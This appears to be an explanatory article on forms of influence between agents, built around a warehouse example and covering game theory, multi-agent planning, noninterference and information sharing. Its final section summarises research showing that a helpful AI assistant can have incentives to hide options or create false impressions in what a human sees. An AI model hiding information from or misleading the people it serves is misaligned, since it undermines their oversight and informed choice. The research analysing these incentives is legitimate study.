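# How one agent influences another: through its perceptions, its outcomes and the parts of the world it cannot observe

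## What are the three forms of influence, and how do they overlap?

When several agents act in the same environment, one agent's action can affect another in three ways. It can change what the other perceives, how well the other does by its own goals, and parts of the environment that the other cannot observe. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on what it receives from its surroundings, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. Decision theory, economics, computer security and AI safety research all study parts of this subject, mostly using different terms. Below, A is the agent that acts and B is the agent affected.

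### Basic concepts

Most of the terms come from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), an overview of reinforcement learning with several agents, describes the basic cycle. The environment is in a state, its full condition at that moment. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was for its task. Payoff is the more general word for this number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

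Agents seldom see the whole state. At each step, an agent receives an observation that may omit much of it, and a policy can respond only to what the observations contain. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that if two states look the same to an agent, it may act the same way in both, even if the best actions differ and it knows what would be best in each.

An agent in this position has to rely on a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the states it might be in. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which a sensor reports which of two rooms holds an object and is correct 85 per cent of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, one report of "left" raises its probability for the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The monograph also matches the terms of the two fields, so that a game theorist's strategy corresponds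 to a policy and a payoff to a reward. The standard model for several agents that share a state, each with its own observations and its own payoff, is the partially observable stochastic game.

A influences B if a different action by A would have changed something in B's situation, with the state before A acts, the other agents' policies and any randomness held the same. The consequences of A's action are not held the same, because the comparison is meant to reveal them. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a counterfactual comparison of this kind to reward learning agents for affecting one another. It distinguishes this from an average causal effect, which covers all the situations that might arise rather than the one that did.

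### The parcel and the lamp

A parcel is equally likely to be in the left or the right bay of a warehouse. A lamp shows B which bay the parcel is in. B can go to only one bay, and earns 10 if the parcel is there and 0 if it is not. When B can see the lamp, it goes to the correct bay every time and earns 10.

Before B moves, A can do nothing, or it can do one of four things:

- cover the lamp;
- remove half the contents of the parcel while B watches, which leaves it worth 5;
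- damage the contents inside the sealed box, which leaves them worth 4, with no mark on the outside;
- move a crate in a locked room that B never enters and has no interest in.

We sort the four interventions by whether they change B's observations and whether they change the payoff B would get from a given course of action, such as going to the left bay when the parcel is there. Both changes are relative to A doing nothing. The figures in brackets are B's expected payoff after each intervention.

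| | Payoff from a given course of action stays the same | Payoff from a given course of action changes |
|---|---|---|
| **B's observations change** | Cover the lamp (5) | Remove half the contents in plain sight (5) |
| **B's observations stay the same** | Move the crate (10) | Damage the contents of the sealed box (4) |

Perceptual influence is only the upper left cell, where B's observations change but its payoffs do not. Outcome-level influence is the whole right-hand column, whether or not B can see what has happened. Influence on the unobserved environment is the whole bottom row, whether or not B's payoffs change. Together the three forms fill the table, and they overlap only in the lower right cell. Damage to the sealed box belongs in that cell, so it is both outcome-level influence and influence on the unobserved environment. Classifying it under only one heading would leave out either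 the harm or the fact that B cannot detect it.

The second question is about a course of action, meaning a fixed series of moves, rather than a policy. Suppose B's policy is to go where the lamp points and to pick a bay at random if the lamp is dark. The expected payoff of that policy falls from 10 to 5 when A covers the lamp. If the question were about policies, covering the lamp would therefore go in the right-hand column with the damaged goods, and the table would no longer distinguish hiding a parcel's location from spoiling its contents. Holding the moves constant preserves this distinction, because going to the left bay is worth 10 if the parcel is there and 0 if it is not, whether or not the lamp is covered.

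A can also change B's observations without B noticing that anything is wrong. If A rewired the lamp to point to the empty bay, B would see an ordinary working lamp and walk to the wrong place. This is still perceptual influence, because B's observation differs from the one it would otherwise have had.

The bottom row depends on when B's observations end. If B opens the box at the end of its errand, or learns what it has earned, the damage shows up in its observations, though too late to help. The example assumes that the box stays sealed and that someone else settles the account later.

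The crate is a marginal case, and one could reasonably deny that A influences B by moving it. It counts here because B's situation includes the whole state of the environment B shares with A. A crate that doesn't affect B's current errand may also block its way on the next one.

### Direct and mediated influence

B loses 5 on average when the lamp is covered, as much as when half the parcel's contents are removed. With half the contents gone, B walks to the correct bay and collects a parcel worth 5. With the lamp covered, the parcel is still worth 10 and still within reach, but B has to guess where it is and guesses wrong half the time, so in any single run B loses either nothing or the full 10. A telephone call giving the parcel's location would eliminate the loss caused by covering the lamp, but no information could restore the missing contents.

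Influence is mediated when it reaches B's payoff or conduct only through a later choice by B or by a third agent. The test is whether the effect remains when those later choices are held at what they would have been had A done nothing. If B still walks to the correct bay, the covered lamp does not lower its payoff, but the damaged contents still lower it by 6, so only the damage is a direct influence. Influence can also be mediated without changing what B perceives. If A leaves the loading door unlocked and a passer-by steals half the contents, the payoff from B's course of action changes only because the passer-by chose to steal.

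*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) made this test into a measurable quantity. It describes a world in which the original action stands while selected agents behave as they would have behaved after a different one. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, built on it to split the whole effect of an action in two. Their method amounts to comparing three outcomes:

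- Y₀, the outcome that in fact occurred;
- Y₁, the outcome if all later choices change as they would have after the altered action, but the environment otherwise behaves as though that action had never changed;
- Y₂, the outcome if the choices and the environment both respond.

The total effect, Y₂ − Y₀, is the sum of the part that passes through agents' choices, Y₁ − Y₀, and the part that passes through the environment, Y₂ − Y₁. In their formal model every agent sees the whole state, but the same arithmetic applies to the parcel. We start from a run in which A did nothing and B earned 10. The other figures are expected values.

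| A's altered action | Y₀ | Y₁ | Y₂ | Through B's choice | Through the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the lamp | 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Damage the contents | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 2 | −5 | −3 |

The last row explains why the environment's part has to be measured from the world in which B is already guessing, a feature of the method that Triantafyllou and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Measuring each part separately from what in fact happened gives a loss of 5 from the guess and 6 from the damage, or 11 altogether, when B has lost only 8. B loses 6 to the damage only if it reaches the parcel, and with the lamp covered it does so half the time.

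Most real cases combine more than one form of influence. One of their examples is a simulated patient with sepsis, treated by a clinician and an AI system that recommends treatments. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at the tenth step and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Of that effect, 45.6 per cent passes through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54.4 per cent through the patient's condition. They suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician who could not be expected to predict the AI's later responses might be held responsible for 73.5 per cent of the effect rather than all of it.

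Calculating these percentages requires assumptions about how chance enters the model, as well as the record of the case, because different causal models can fit the same data but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. The parcel example avoids this problem because its workings are fully known.

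The method also divides the agents' part of the effect among individual agents, and it can assign a share of zero to an agent that acts only through others. In a second experiment, two software actors carried coloured objects across a grid on instructions from a language model. The experimenters forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model responded with a new destination for it, but the model's share of the effect was zero because its instructions could change the grid only through the actors. The whole of the agents' part went to the actor that carried the object.

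### Earlier ways of dividing the ground

The names of the three forms are descriptive rather than standard, and the words in them have other uses. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* uses "influence" in a technique for removing hidden parts of the state from an agent's decision problem without any loss in value. The closest published match to covering the lamp is "observation interference", which *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines as an action that gives a human only a subset of the information that an otherwise equivalent action would give.

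"Interference" had an older and broader meaning in the study of artificial agents. Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, started from the fact that agents share a world, and defined interference and dependence before anything that involves one agent thinking about another. A later paper in the same tradition, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), defines interference as positive when one agent's action favours another's goals and negative when it hampers them. One agent depends on another when it lacks the means to reach a goal and the other has them, whether or not either is aware of it.

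Castelfranchi contrasted this with social action, which requires the acting agent to have a mind. Its weak form is based on beliefs about what is in another agent's mind, and its strong form involves goals about that agent's mind and actions.

This division differs from the table's. Covering the lamp, removing half the contents and damaging the rest all hamper B's goal, so all three are negative interference, while moving the crate is not interference. Whether any of them is also social action depends on A's purpose. Hanging a coat over the lamp is only interference if A does it without thinking of B, but it is also strong social action if A does it so that B will go to the wrong bay, even though B's observations and losses are the same in both cases. Castelfranchi's categories therefore take account of A's purposes, which the table omits, but his notion of interference groups together losses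 that the table separates.

The other scheme comes from perceptual control theory, a theory of behaviour that treats living things as control systems, somewhat like thermostats. *Structures of Autonomous Perceptual Control Systems* describes a control unit that forms a perceptual signal from its inputs and compares it with a reference value. The difference, or error, drives an output that acts on the environment to bring the perception back towards the reference. Anything else that affects the inputs is a disturbance.

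*Kinds of influence between pairs of control units* applies this to two units that share a world. A unit's side effects are its effects on parts of the world that do not influence anything it can detect. When these effects reach another unit's inputs, they act as a disturbance, which is very common according to the text. Occasionally they help by shielding the other unit from a different disturbance, as a farmer's work shields a consumer from bad harvests. Conflict arises when two units try to hold the same variable at different values, such as when one tries to keep a door open and the other tries to keep it shut. It tends to escalate because many control units accumulate error and push harder the longer the error lasts.

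"Undetected" in this theory refers to the acting agent, whereas the bottom row of the table concerns what B cannot observe. The theory also defines a goal as a perception at its reference value, which merges the table's two questions into one. By changing what B perceives, a disturbance also changes how far B is from its goal. Hidden damage to the parcel fits this theory badly because B still perceives a sealed box in good order, as it wants to, so no error arises and B has nothing to correct.

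*Social Control* (2021), a later textbook chapter, sorts interactions between control systems into cooperative, conflictive and manipulative. Manipulative interactions are attempts by one system to control another's behaviour, which comes close to Castelfranchi's strong social action. The earlier text also has a category called hierarchy, in which the output of one unit sets or shifts the reference value of another. This has no counterpart in the table, which takes B's payoffs as given, whereas in a hierarchy A changes what B is trying to achieve. If A could change B's orders so that B had to fetch the crate from the locked room, moving that crate would no longer be harmless.

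## How can the three forms be defined exactly?

The partially observable stochastic game gives each form of influence a definite place. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling set the game out in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a probability for each possible starting state and a fixed number of steps, and each agent has its own actions and possible observations. Three functions govern each step. With A as agent 1 and B as agent 2, they are:

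- the transition function, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), which gives the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
- the observation function, O(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′), which gives the probability that the agents then receive observations o₁ and o₂;
- the reward function, R₂(s, a₁, a₂, s′), which gives B's reward for the step. A has a reward function of its own, R₁.

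In the warehouse, the state specifies which bay holds the parcel, what the contents are worth, whether the lamp is covered, and where B and the crate are. The transition function determines what happens to the contents when A damages them. The observation function makes the lamp's reading depend on the parcel's bay as long as the lamp is uncovered, and the reward function gives B a reward equal to the value of the contents if it goes to the correct bay.

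A's action appears in all three functions, and A has no other way to affect B. The effect can be immediate or delayed. If A holds a hand over the lamp, its action changes B's observation in the same step. If A hangs a coat over the lamp and leaves, its action changes the state, which then affects B's observations for as long as the coat stays there.

When all the agents share one reward function, planning researchers call the game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Garrido-Merchán considers this only a difference in name.

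### Definitions by comparison

Suppose A either takes the action in question or does nothing, with chance and the other conditions held fixed as in the definition of influence. For each course of action open to B, the game then produces a sequence of states, a sequence of observations for B and a total payoff for B. Comparing the results of A's action with the results of doing nothing gives the three definitions:

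- A's action is a perceptual influence if B's observations differ for at least one course of action, while B's payoff is the same for all of them.
- It is an outcome-level influence if B's payoff differs for at least one course of action.
- It is an influence on the unobserved environment if the states differ for at least one course of action, while B's observations are the same for all of them.

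These definitions put the four warehouse interventions in the same cells as before, but this classification depends on which courses of action are open to B. If B could open the sealed box, the damage would change what B observed under that course of action, so it would no longer count as unobserved even if B never opened the box. Finding out what B misses on a particular errand requires limiting the comparison to the course of action B actually follows.

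An action with several effects needs a separate comparison for each. If A covers the lamp and damages the contents with one action, both B's observations and its payoff change, so in a single comparison the action would look like removing half the contents in plain sight. Comparing the effects separately shows that B can see the dark lamp but not the damage.

The game's functions give only probabilities, so holding chance fixed in a single run requires the assumptions about chance described earlier. For example, if A swaps one fair coin for another before the toss that decides the parcel's bay, every probability stays the same, but the parcel may end up in the other bay.

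### Three kinds of independence

In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) took the opposite approach and stated when agents do not affect one another's problems. Their main example is a team of Mars rovers that each explore their own area and cannot contact one another until the next report to ground control.

They divide the state into separate parts. For two agents, s₁ contains the features that agent 1 observes and affects, s₂ contains the features that agent 2 observes and affects, and s₀ contains external features that neither can affect, such as the weather or the time. An agent's local state is its own part together with s₀. Their conditions apply to every agent, and for B they are as follows.

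**Transition independence.** B's next local state depends only on its own local state, its own action and the external features:

Pr(s′₂ | s₀, s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s′₀, s′₁) = P₂(s′₂ | s₀, s₂, a₂, s′₀)

The external features change only in response to their own previous values. The rovers meet this condition because driving and collecting data change a rover's own location and data, and two rovers can work at the same site without interfering with each other.

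**Observation independence.** B's observation depends only on its own action and on its local state before and after that action:

Pr(o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁) = O₂(o₂ | s₀, s₂, a₂, s′₀, s′₂)

No rover may change the world in a way that another can detect. Becker and colleagues give the example of a rover that leaves a marker on a rock, which the condition allows only if the other rover cannot detect the marker.

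**Reward independence.** The team's reward is a function of separate local rewards, and raising any local reward always raises the team's reward:

R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) = f(R₁(s₀, s₁, a₁, s′₀, s′₁), R₂(s₀, s₂, a₂, s′₀, s′₂))

In the simplest case, the team's reward is the sum of the local rewards. This does not hold for the rovers, because two of them can collect data at the same site. At one shared site, the data are worth 9 and a second collection adds nothing, so the team receives 9 instead of 18. At another, the data are worth 5 to each rover, but the two sets complement each other, so the team receives 15 instead of 10.

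For agents with separate payoffs, such as A and B, the natural counterpart is the condition that B's payoff depends only on B's local state and action. A fifth intervention violates this condition. Suppose the customer needs only one copy of the parcel, and A delivers a duplicate before B arrives. B sees the same lamp, goes to the same bay and delivers the same undamaged parcel, but earns 0.

The other interventions also fit this scheme if the parcel's contents belong to B's part of the state and the lamp's cover and the crate belong to A's.

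| A's action | Condition that fails | Form of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the lamp | Observation independence | Perceptual |
| Remove half the contents in plain sight | Transition independence | Outcome-level |
| Damage the contents of the sealed box | Transition independence | Outcome-level, and on the unobserved environment |
| Deliver a duplicate out of B's sight | Reward independence | Outcome-level, and on the unobserved environment |
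| Move the crate | None | On the unobserved environment |

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004), Goldman and Zilberstein describe similar failures for two robots trying to meet on a grid. If each robot carries a flashlight, switching it on or off can change what the other sees, so observation independence fails, much as it does with the covered lamp. If the robots can push the same obstacle from different sides, where each ends up can depend on what the other does, so transition independence fails.

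### Why the conditions and the forms do not match

A violates transition independence both by removing half the contents in plain sight and by damaging them inside a sealed box, because each action changes B's part of the state. The cases differ in whether B's observations depend on the contents, which transition independence does not address. Observation independence does not distinguish the cases either. It holds in both because B's observation depends only on B's local state, even though A has changed that state. Observation independence therefore prevents A from changing what B sees only if transition independence also holds.

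The sealed box and the duplicate show the opposite mismatch. They violate different conditions but belong in the same cell of the original table, because each lowers B's payoff without changing B's observations. Moving the crate violates no condition. If all three conditions hold, A cannot change B's observations or payoff, but A can still change its own part of the state without B detecting it, as with the marker on the rock.

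Which conditions hold also depends on how the modeller divides the state. If the modeller put the parcel's contents in A's part instead of B's, damaging them would violate reward independence but not transition independence, because B's payoff would then depend on A's part of the state. The warehouse itself would be the same, and the damage would still be outcome-level influence that B cannot see.

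A condition can fail even when neither agent has affected the other. If each agent watches a different lamp on the same faulty circuit, the lamps may flicker together, so one agent's observation helps to predict the other's. This violates observation independence unless the model includes the circuit among the external features.

### The cost of each coupling

The conditions were designed for a different purpose, which is to find out how hard it is to plan for a team. The usual question is whether the agents have a set of policies, one each, whose expected total reward reaches a given figure. Computer scientists sort such questions into classes by their worst-case difficulty:

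- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, although finding one may take much longer.
- NEXP contains those for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, because the solution itself may be exponentially long.

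A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as anything in that class. No fast general method is known for NP-complete problems, and provably none exists for NEXP-complete problems.

| How the agents' problems are connected | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| In any way | NEXP-complete |
| Only through transitions and observations | NEXP-complete |
| Only through rewards, with each agent seeing its whole local state | NP-complete |
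| Not at all, with each agent seeing its whole local state | P-complete, as separate single-agent problems |

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved the general result, which holds for as few as two agents, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000). The proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles have to cover a board and only certain tiles may be neighbours. The board's width is written in binary, so the board can be exponentially larger than the puzzle's description. In the corresponding game, each of two agents is asked about one square and answers with a tile, without knowing the other's square. They can be certain of giving compatible answers only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board.

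The difficulty comes largely from what the agents have to remember. In general, an agent's best action may depend on every observation it has received, so its policy must specify an action for each possible sequence of observations. By Goldman and Zilberstein's count, an agent with 2 actions, 2 possible observations and 10 steps has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. If the agents' transitions and observations are independent and each agent sees its whole local state, an agent needs only that state and the time to choose its best action. With 2 local states, the same agent has 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, also attribute the difficulty of these problems mainly to memory.

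The problem remains hard even when agents are connected only through rewards. Becker and colleagues show this with a one-step task in which each of two agents sees a random number and chooses an action, and the reward depends on both numbers and both actions. Even this task is NP-complete, because the best response to one number depends on what the other agent would do for each number it might see.

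Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control* examines the reverse case, in which rewards are independent but transitions and observations are not, and finds that the problem is as hard as the general one. An agent can leave a record of its action in another agent's part of the state, and a reward that looks local can then depend on that record. The problem is just as hard when agents affect only which actions are available to one another. In the paper's example, two people ignore each other except that there is only one rowboat for crossing a stream, and whoever takes it leaves the other without one.

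The problem's complexity depends on the number of connections as well as their kind. Allen and Zilberstein also studied agents that affect one another only through particular events, such as one agent finishing a task that another needs done first. If the number of these dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the problem is in NP, but if it can grow in proportion to the number of states, the problem is NEXP-complete.

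How much an influence harms B, and whether B can see it, therefore do not determine how hard it is to plan around. The duplicate is worse for B than the damage, but a connection through rewards is easier to plan for. These results concern the worst case and assume a team that knows the model and plans in advance. Allen and Zilberstein point out that many real problems that have these connections can be solved in reasonable time.

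### Summarising A's influence on B

When the conditions fail, B's problem may still depend on only a small part of what A does. Oliehoek and colleagues compare B to a waiter who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. Their method, influence-based abstraction, takes the other agents' policies as given and builds a smaller problem for B that leaves out most of the environment.

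The first step is to choose the features in B's local model. It must include every feature that directly affects B's observations or rewards, whether or not B can observe it. B's local model therefore includes the contents of the sealed box but not the crate.

An influence link is any connection from outside the local model to something inside it. The outside end is the influence source, and the inside end is the influence destination. In one example, two robots search a house for a lost object. The second robot's local model contains its own location, the object's location and whether either robot has found the object. The first robot's location is outside this model but affects whether the object has been found, so it is the source and the "found" variable is the destination.

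B needs to know only how likely each value of the source is, given what has happened in its local model. These probabilities are the incoming influence, written I(u | D), where u is a value of the source and D is the part of B's local history that helps to predict it. D must contain enough that the rest of the local history would not improve the prediction. In the house search, D includes the history of the "found" variable, because if the object is still missing after several steps, the first robot has probably been searching elsewhere. In another example, a satellite can send a route to a rover, and the rover needs to remember only whether and when the route arrived.

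The method then replaces the missing part of the environment with a weighted average. If x is the current local state and x′ is a possible new value of the destination, then

Pr(x′ | x, D, a₂) = Σᵤ Pr(x′ | x, a₂, u) · I(u | D)

The result is an ordinary single-agent problem whose state consists of x and D. Under any policy B might use, each sequence of observations and rewards has the same probability in this small problem as in the full game. B's best policy in the small problem is therefore also its best policy in the full game, with no loss of value.

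The warehouse shows why D matters. Suppose A never touches boxes in the right bay but damages 60 per cent of those in the left bay. A parcel in the right bay is worth 10, and one in the left bay is worth 6.4 on average. Instead of fetching the parcel, B can take another job worth 7. If D includes the bay, B fetches the parcel only when it is on the right, and earns 8.5 on average. If the summary gives only the overall rate of damage, 30 per cent, every parcel appears to be worth 8.2, so B always fetches the parcel and earns 8.2 on average.

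"No loss in value" refers only to B's payoff. The small problem leaves out the crate because the crate does not affect this errand, so the summary cannot show that A moved it. B needs a new local model if its next errand takes it into the locked room.

Working out the incoming influence can be as hard as the problem it is meant to simplify, so the method helps when the influence is easy to calculate or when B can reuse it. The method also requires the other agents to have fixed policies. A fixed policy can be a rule for learning, as long as the model tracks the history the agent learns from. A common shortcut is to leave out that history and treat the other agents as an unchanging part of the environment, but Garrido-Merchán points out that this is incorrect when all the agents are learning at once.

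### Deleting A's commands

Computer security has a simpler test that requires no probabilities or policies. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine that several users operate by giving commands. Each command changes the machine's state, and the state determines what output each user sees. One group of users is noninterfering with another if the first group's commands do not affect what the second group sees.

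The test takes a sequence of commands from all the users, deletes those of the first group and runs the rest from the same starting state. For A and B, if w is the full sequence, the condition is

view_B(w) = view_B(w with A's commands deleted)

and it has to hold for every possible sequence. In one of their examples, the commands in question create, change or delete a file. If these commands are noninterfering with a certain user and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always tell that user that there is no such file, whatever the others have done.

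In the warehouse, suppose the parcel starts in the left bay. B looks at the lamp, walks to the left bay and delivers the parcel. If A covers the lamp first, B sees a dark lamp. Deleting A's command makes the lamp read "left" again, so covering the lamp fails the test. Removing half the contents in plain sight also fails. Damaging the contents of the sealed box passes, because B sees the same lamp and the same intact box with or without A's command.

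The damage would fail the test if B had a command for opening the box, even if B never used it, because the test covers every sequence of commands that B could produce. The test covers only what the system itself shows its users. Goguen and Meseguer note that users may get information in other ways, which their model does not describe.

The test does not detect hidden damage because it compares only outputs, which do not include B's payoff. We can use the same deletion to compare payoffs. It leaves B's own commands unchanged, so B's course of action stays constant, as the definition of outcome-level influence requires.

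| A's action | B's observations when A's command is deleted | B's payoff when A's command is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the lamp | Change | Stays the same |
| Remove half the contents in plain sight | Change | Changes |
| Damage the contents of the sealed box | Stay the same | Changes |
| Deliver a duplicate out of B's sight | Stay the same | Changes |
| Move the crate | Stay the same | Stays the same |

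The two comparisons together reproduce the original table. Noninterference alone separates only the rows, so it groups the ruined parcel with the harmless crate. This is reasonable for its original purpose of controlling the flow of information, since B learns nothing from either, but it is a poor guarantee that A has done B no harm.

### When A shares what it knows

The tests so far have taken B's information as given. Control theorists call the pattern of who knows what, and when, an information structure. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, study how this pattern affects how hard it is to plan for a team. A structure is quasi-classical if every agent knows the information of all the agents that influence it, directly or indirectly, and non-classical otherwise. The same agent at two different times counts as two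 agents here.

When the lamp is dark and A has told B nothing, what B should conclude depends on A's policy. If A covers the lamp only when it points left, B learns as much from a dark lamp as from a lit one, but if A covers it at random, B learns nothing from a dark lamp. Agents in this position have a reason to choose actions for what they signal, and a planner has to consider what each observation would mean under every policy A might have followed. If A shares what it saw and did, B can draw its conclusions from those facts without knowing A's policy.

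Liu and colleagues show that this can make planning much easier. They assume that the agents' combined observations are reasonably informative about the state. Even with that assumption, planning is generally intractable if the structure is non-classical. For several quasi-classical examples that meet some further conditions, they give methods that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponential time.

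A further condition is that agents may share private information but must choose which items to share using only what everyone already knows. If the choice could depend on the private information itself, the choice would become another signal, and finding the best policies would again be hard.

How much sharing helps B depends on the form of influence. Sharing, like the telephone call, can make up for a covered lamp, but only if A read the lamp before covering it. If A didn't look, it has nothing useful to share, and B still has to guess. The structure is quasi-classical in both cases because the definition requires only that B know what A knew, whether or not A knew where the parcel was.

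When A damages parcels, sharing lets B avoid the damaged ones. In the example with the other job, B earned 8.5 on average when it knew only how often A damages boxes in the left bay. If A reports each case of damage, B takes the other job in those cases and fetches the parcel otherwise, which raises its average to 9.1. No information can recover the remaining loss of 0.9.

These results assume honest agents with a common goal. In Liu and colleagues' model, an agent can withhold information but cannot send a false report, because it can share only what it has observed or done.

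## What can an agent achieve by changing only what another agent perceives?

If B's goal concerns the parcel rather than B's own perceptions, changing what B perceives can affect B's payoff only through a later choice by B or someone else. How much A can achieve depends on how well B interprets what it sees, and especially on whether B knows A's policy.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

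*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell, 2025) examines whether an AI assistant could have a reason to hide information from a human whose goal it shares. In the paper's model, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Each might see only part of the state.

Signal Y is at most as informative as signal X if someone who sees X could produce Y from it without knowing the state. The procedure, called garbling, may use chance, but it must give Y the right probabilities in every state. For example, a lamp that is always right can be garbled into one that is right 85 per cent of the time by reversing each reading with a 15 per cent chance. No procedure can recover the reliable lamp's readings from the unreliable lamp's, so the reliable lamp is strictly more informative.

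An action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the state and on the immediate reward, but would give the human a more informative observation whatever the human does. This definition covers actions that remove information, but not those that only create false impressions. Holding a hand over the lamp fits it. Rewiring the lamp so that it always points to the empty bay does not, because anyone who knew about the rewiring could reverse each reading and lose no information.

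Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for a helpful assistant to interfere with what a person observes, even though someone deciding alone can always ignore extra information and so cannot expect to do worse with it.

An assistant can pass on information that only it has by changing what a human sees. Suppose a human wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics processors (GPUs), and sees a list of the available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine. It cannot send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If one of four versions is compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, the human always succeeds. Each removal is an interfering action, and every optimal pair of policies in this game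 requires such removals. The human does not need to know about them.

This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information. In another example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and earns 0. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation has worked and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

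The incentive to interfere also disappears if the assistant can tell the human what it knows. The proof assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that the human understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice because neither assumption always holds.

An assistant may also interfere with what a human sees to learn what the human wants. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built for ordinary processors (CPUs) but with different makes of chip. The human cares slightly about the make and strongly about whether a computer is built for CPUs or GPUs. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine for the human. The right chip now is worth 1, and the right machine later is worth 10. If the assistant shows the true options, the human picks the preferred chip, but the assistant doesn't learn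 whether the human prefers CPU or GPU machines. If it considers both equally likely, its later choice is worth 5 on average. If it instead makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine, it risks the 1 but learns the preference, so its later choice is worth 10.

The human could make this trick unnecessary by using the choice as a code, such as picking the first computer to indicate a preference for GPUs. The two would have to agree on the code in advance, and the human would have to be willing to give up the preferred chip. Letting the human state the preference is simpler. Messages from the assistant alone do not help, because only the human has the missing information. If both can send messages, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere and the human needs no code.

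### Making a choice easier

The remaining reason arises when the human makes mistakes, and it applies even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues model these mistakes with a standard formula, Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected value and β measures how reliably the human chooses. If the better of two options is worth u and the other is worth 0, the human picks the better one with probability e^(βu)/(e^(βu) + 1). Mistakes are therefore more common when the options are close in value.

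In their example, a human has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, from which the human learns which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which the human learns only which is better. After reading the summary, the human values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. With β = 1, the human's expected payoffs are:

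- manual: ½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · 1 · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.862
- summary: 4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928

Someone who never made mistakes would earn 4 with either the manual or the summary. With the manual, the human almost never picks the worse setting when 7 is at stake, but does so 27 per cent of the time when only 1 is at stake. With the summary, the error rate is 1.8 per cent throughout. The summary is the better choice because the total loss from errors is smaller.

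The manual's length plays no part in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. The result depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and on the value of β. With β = 0.1, the human chooses almost at random, and the manual is better, at 2.60 against 2.39, because it makes the human more likely to be right in the cases where 7 is at stake.

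For any value of β, there is a game in which the best assistant has to interfere with what the human perceives. Messages do not remove this incentive, because the human has too much information to choose well. The incentive disappears only if the human chooses without error.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues tested the incentives in a simulated shopping game. The game has five products, each with two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of the two. The simulated human sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute for some or all of the products and can hide products from the human. Hiding products that score poorly on the assistant's attribute steers the human towards good ones, but also removes products that may score well on the attribute the human sees.

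This trade-off can be calculated exactly for an assistant that sees its attribute for all five products and a human who always picks the best visible score:

| Products hidden | Average score on the assistant's attribute | Average score on the human's attribute | Average value of the chosen product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.800 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 1.417 |
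| 3 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 1.333 |

Hiding four products leaves the human no choice and is no better than hiding none. The best policy is to hide two or three, so that each side's information affects the decision.

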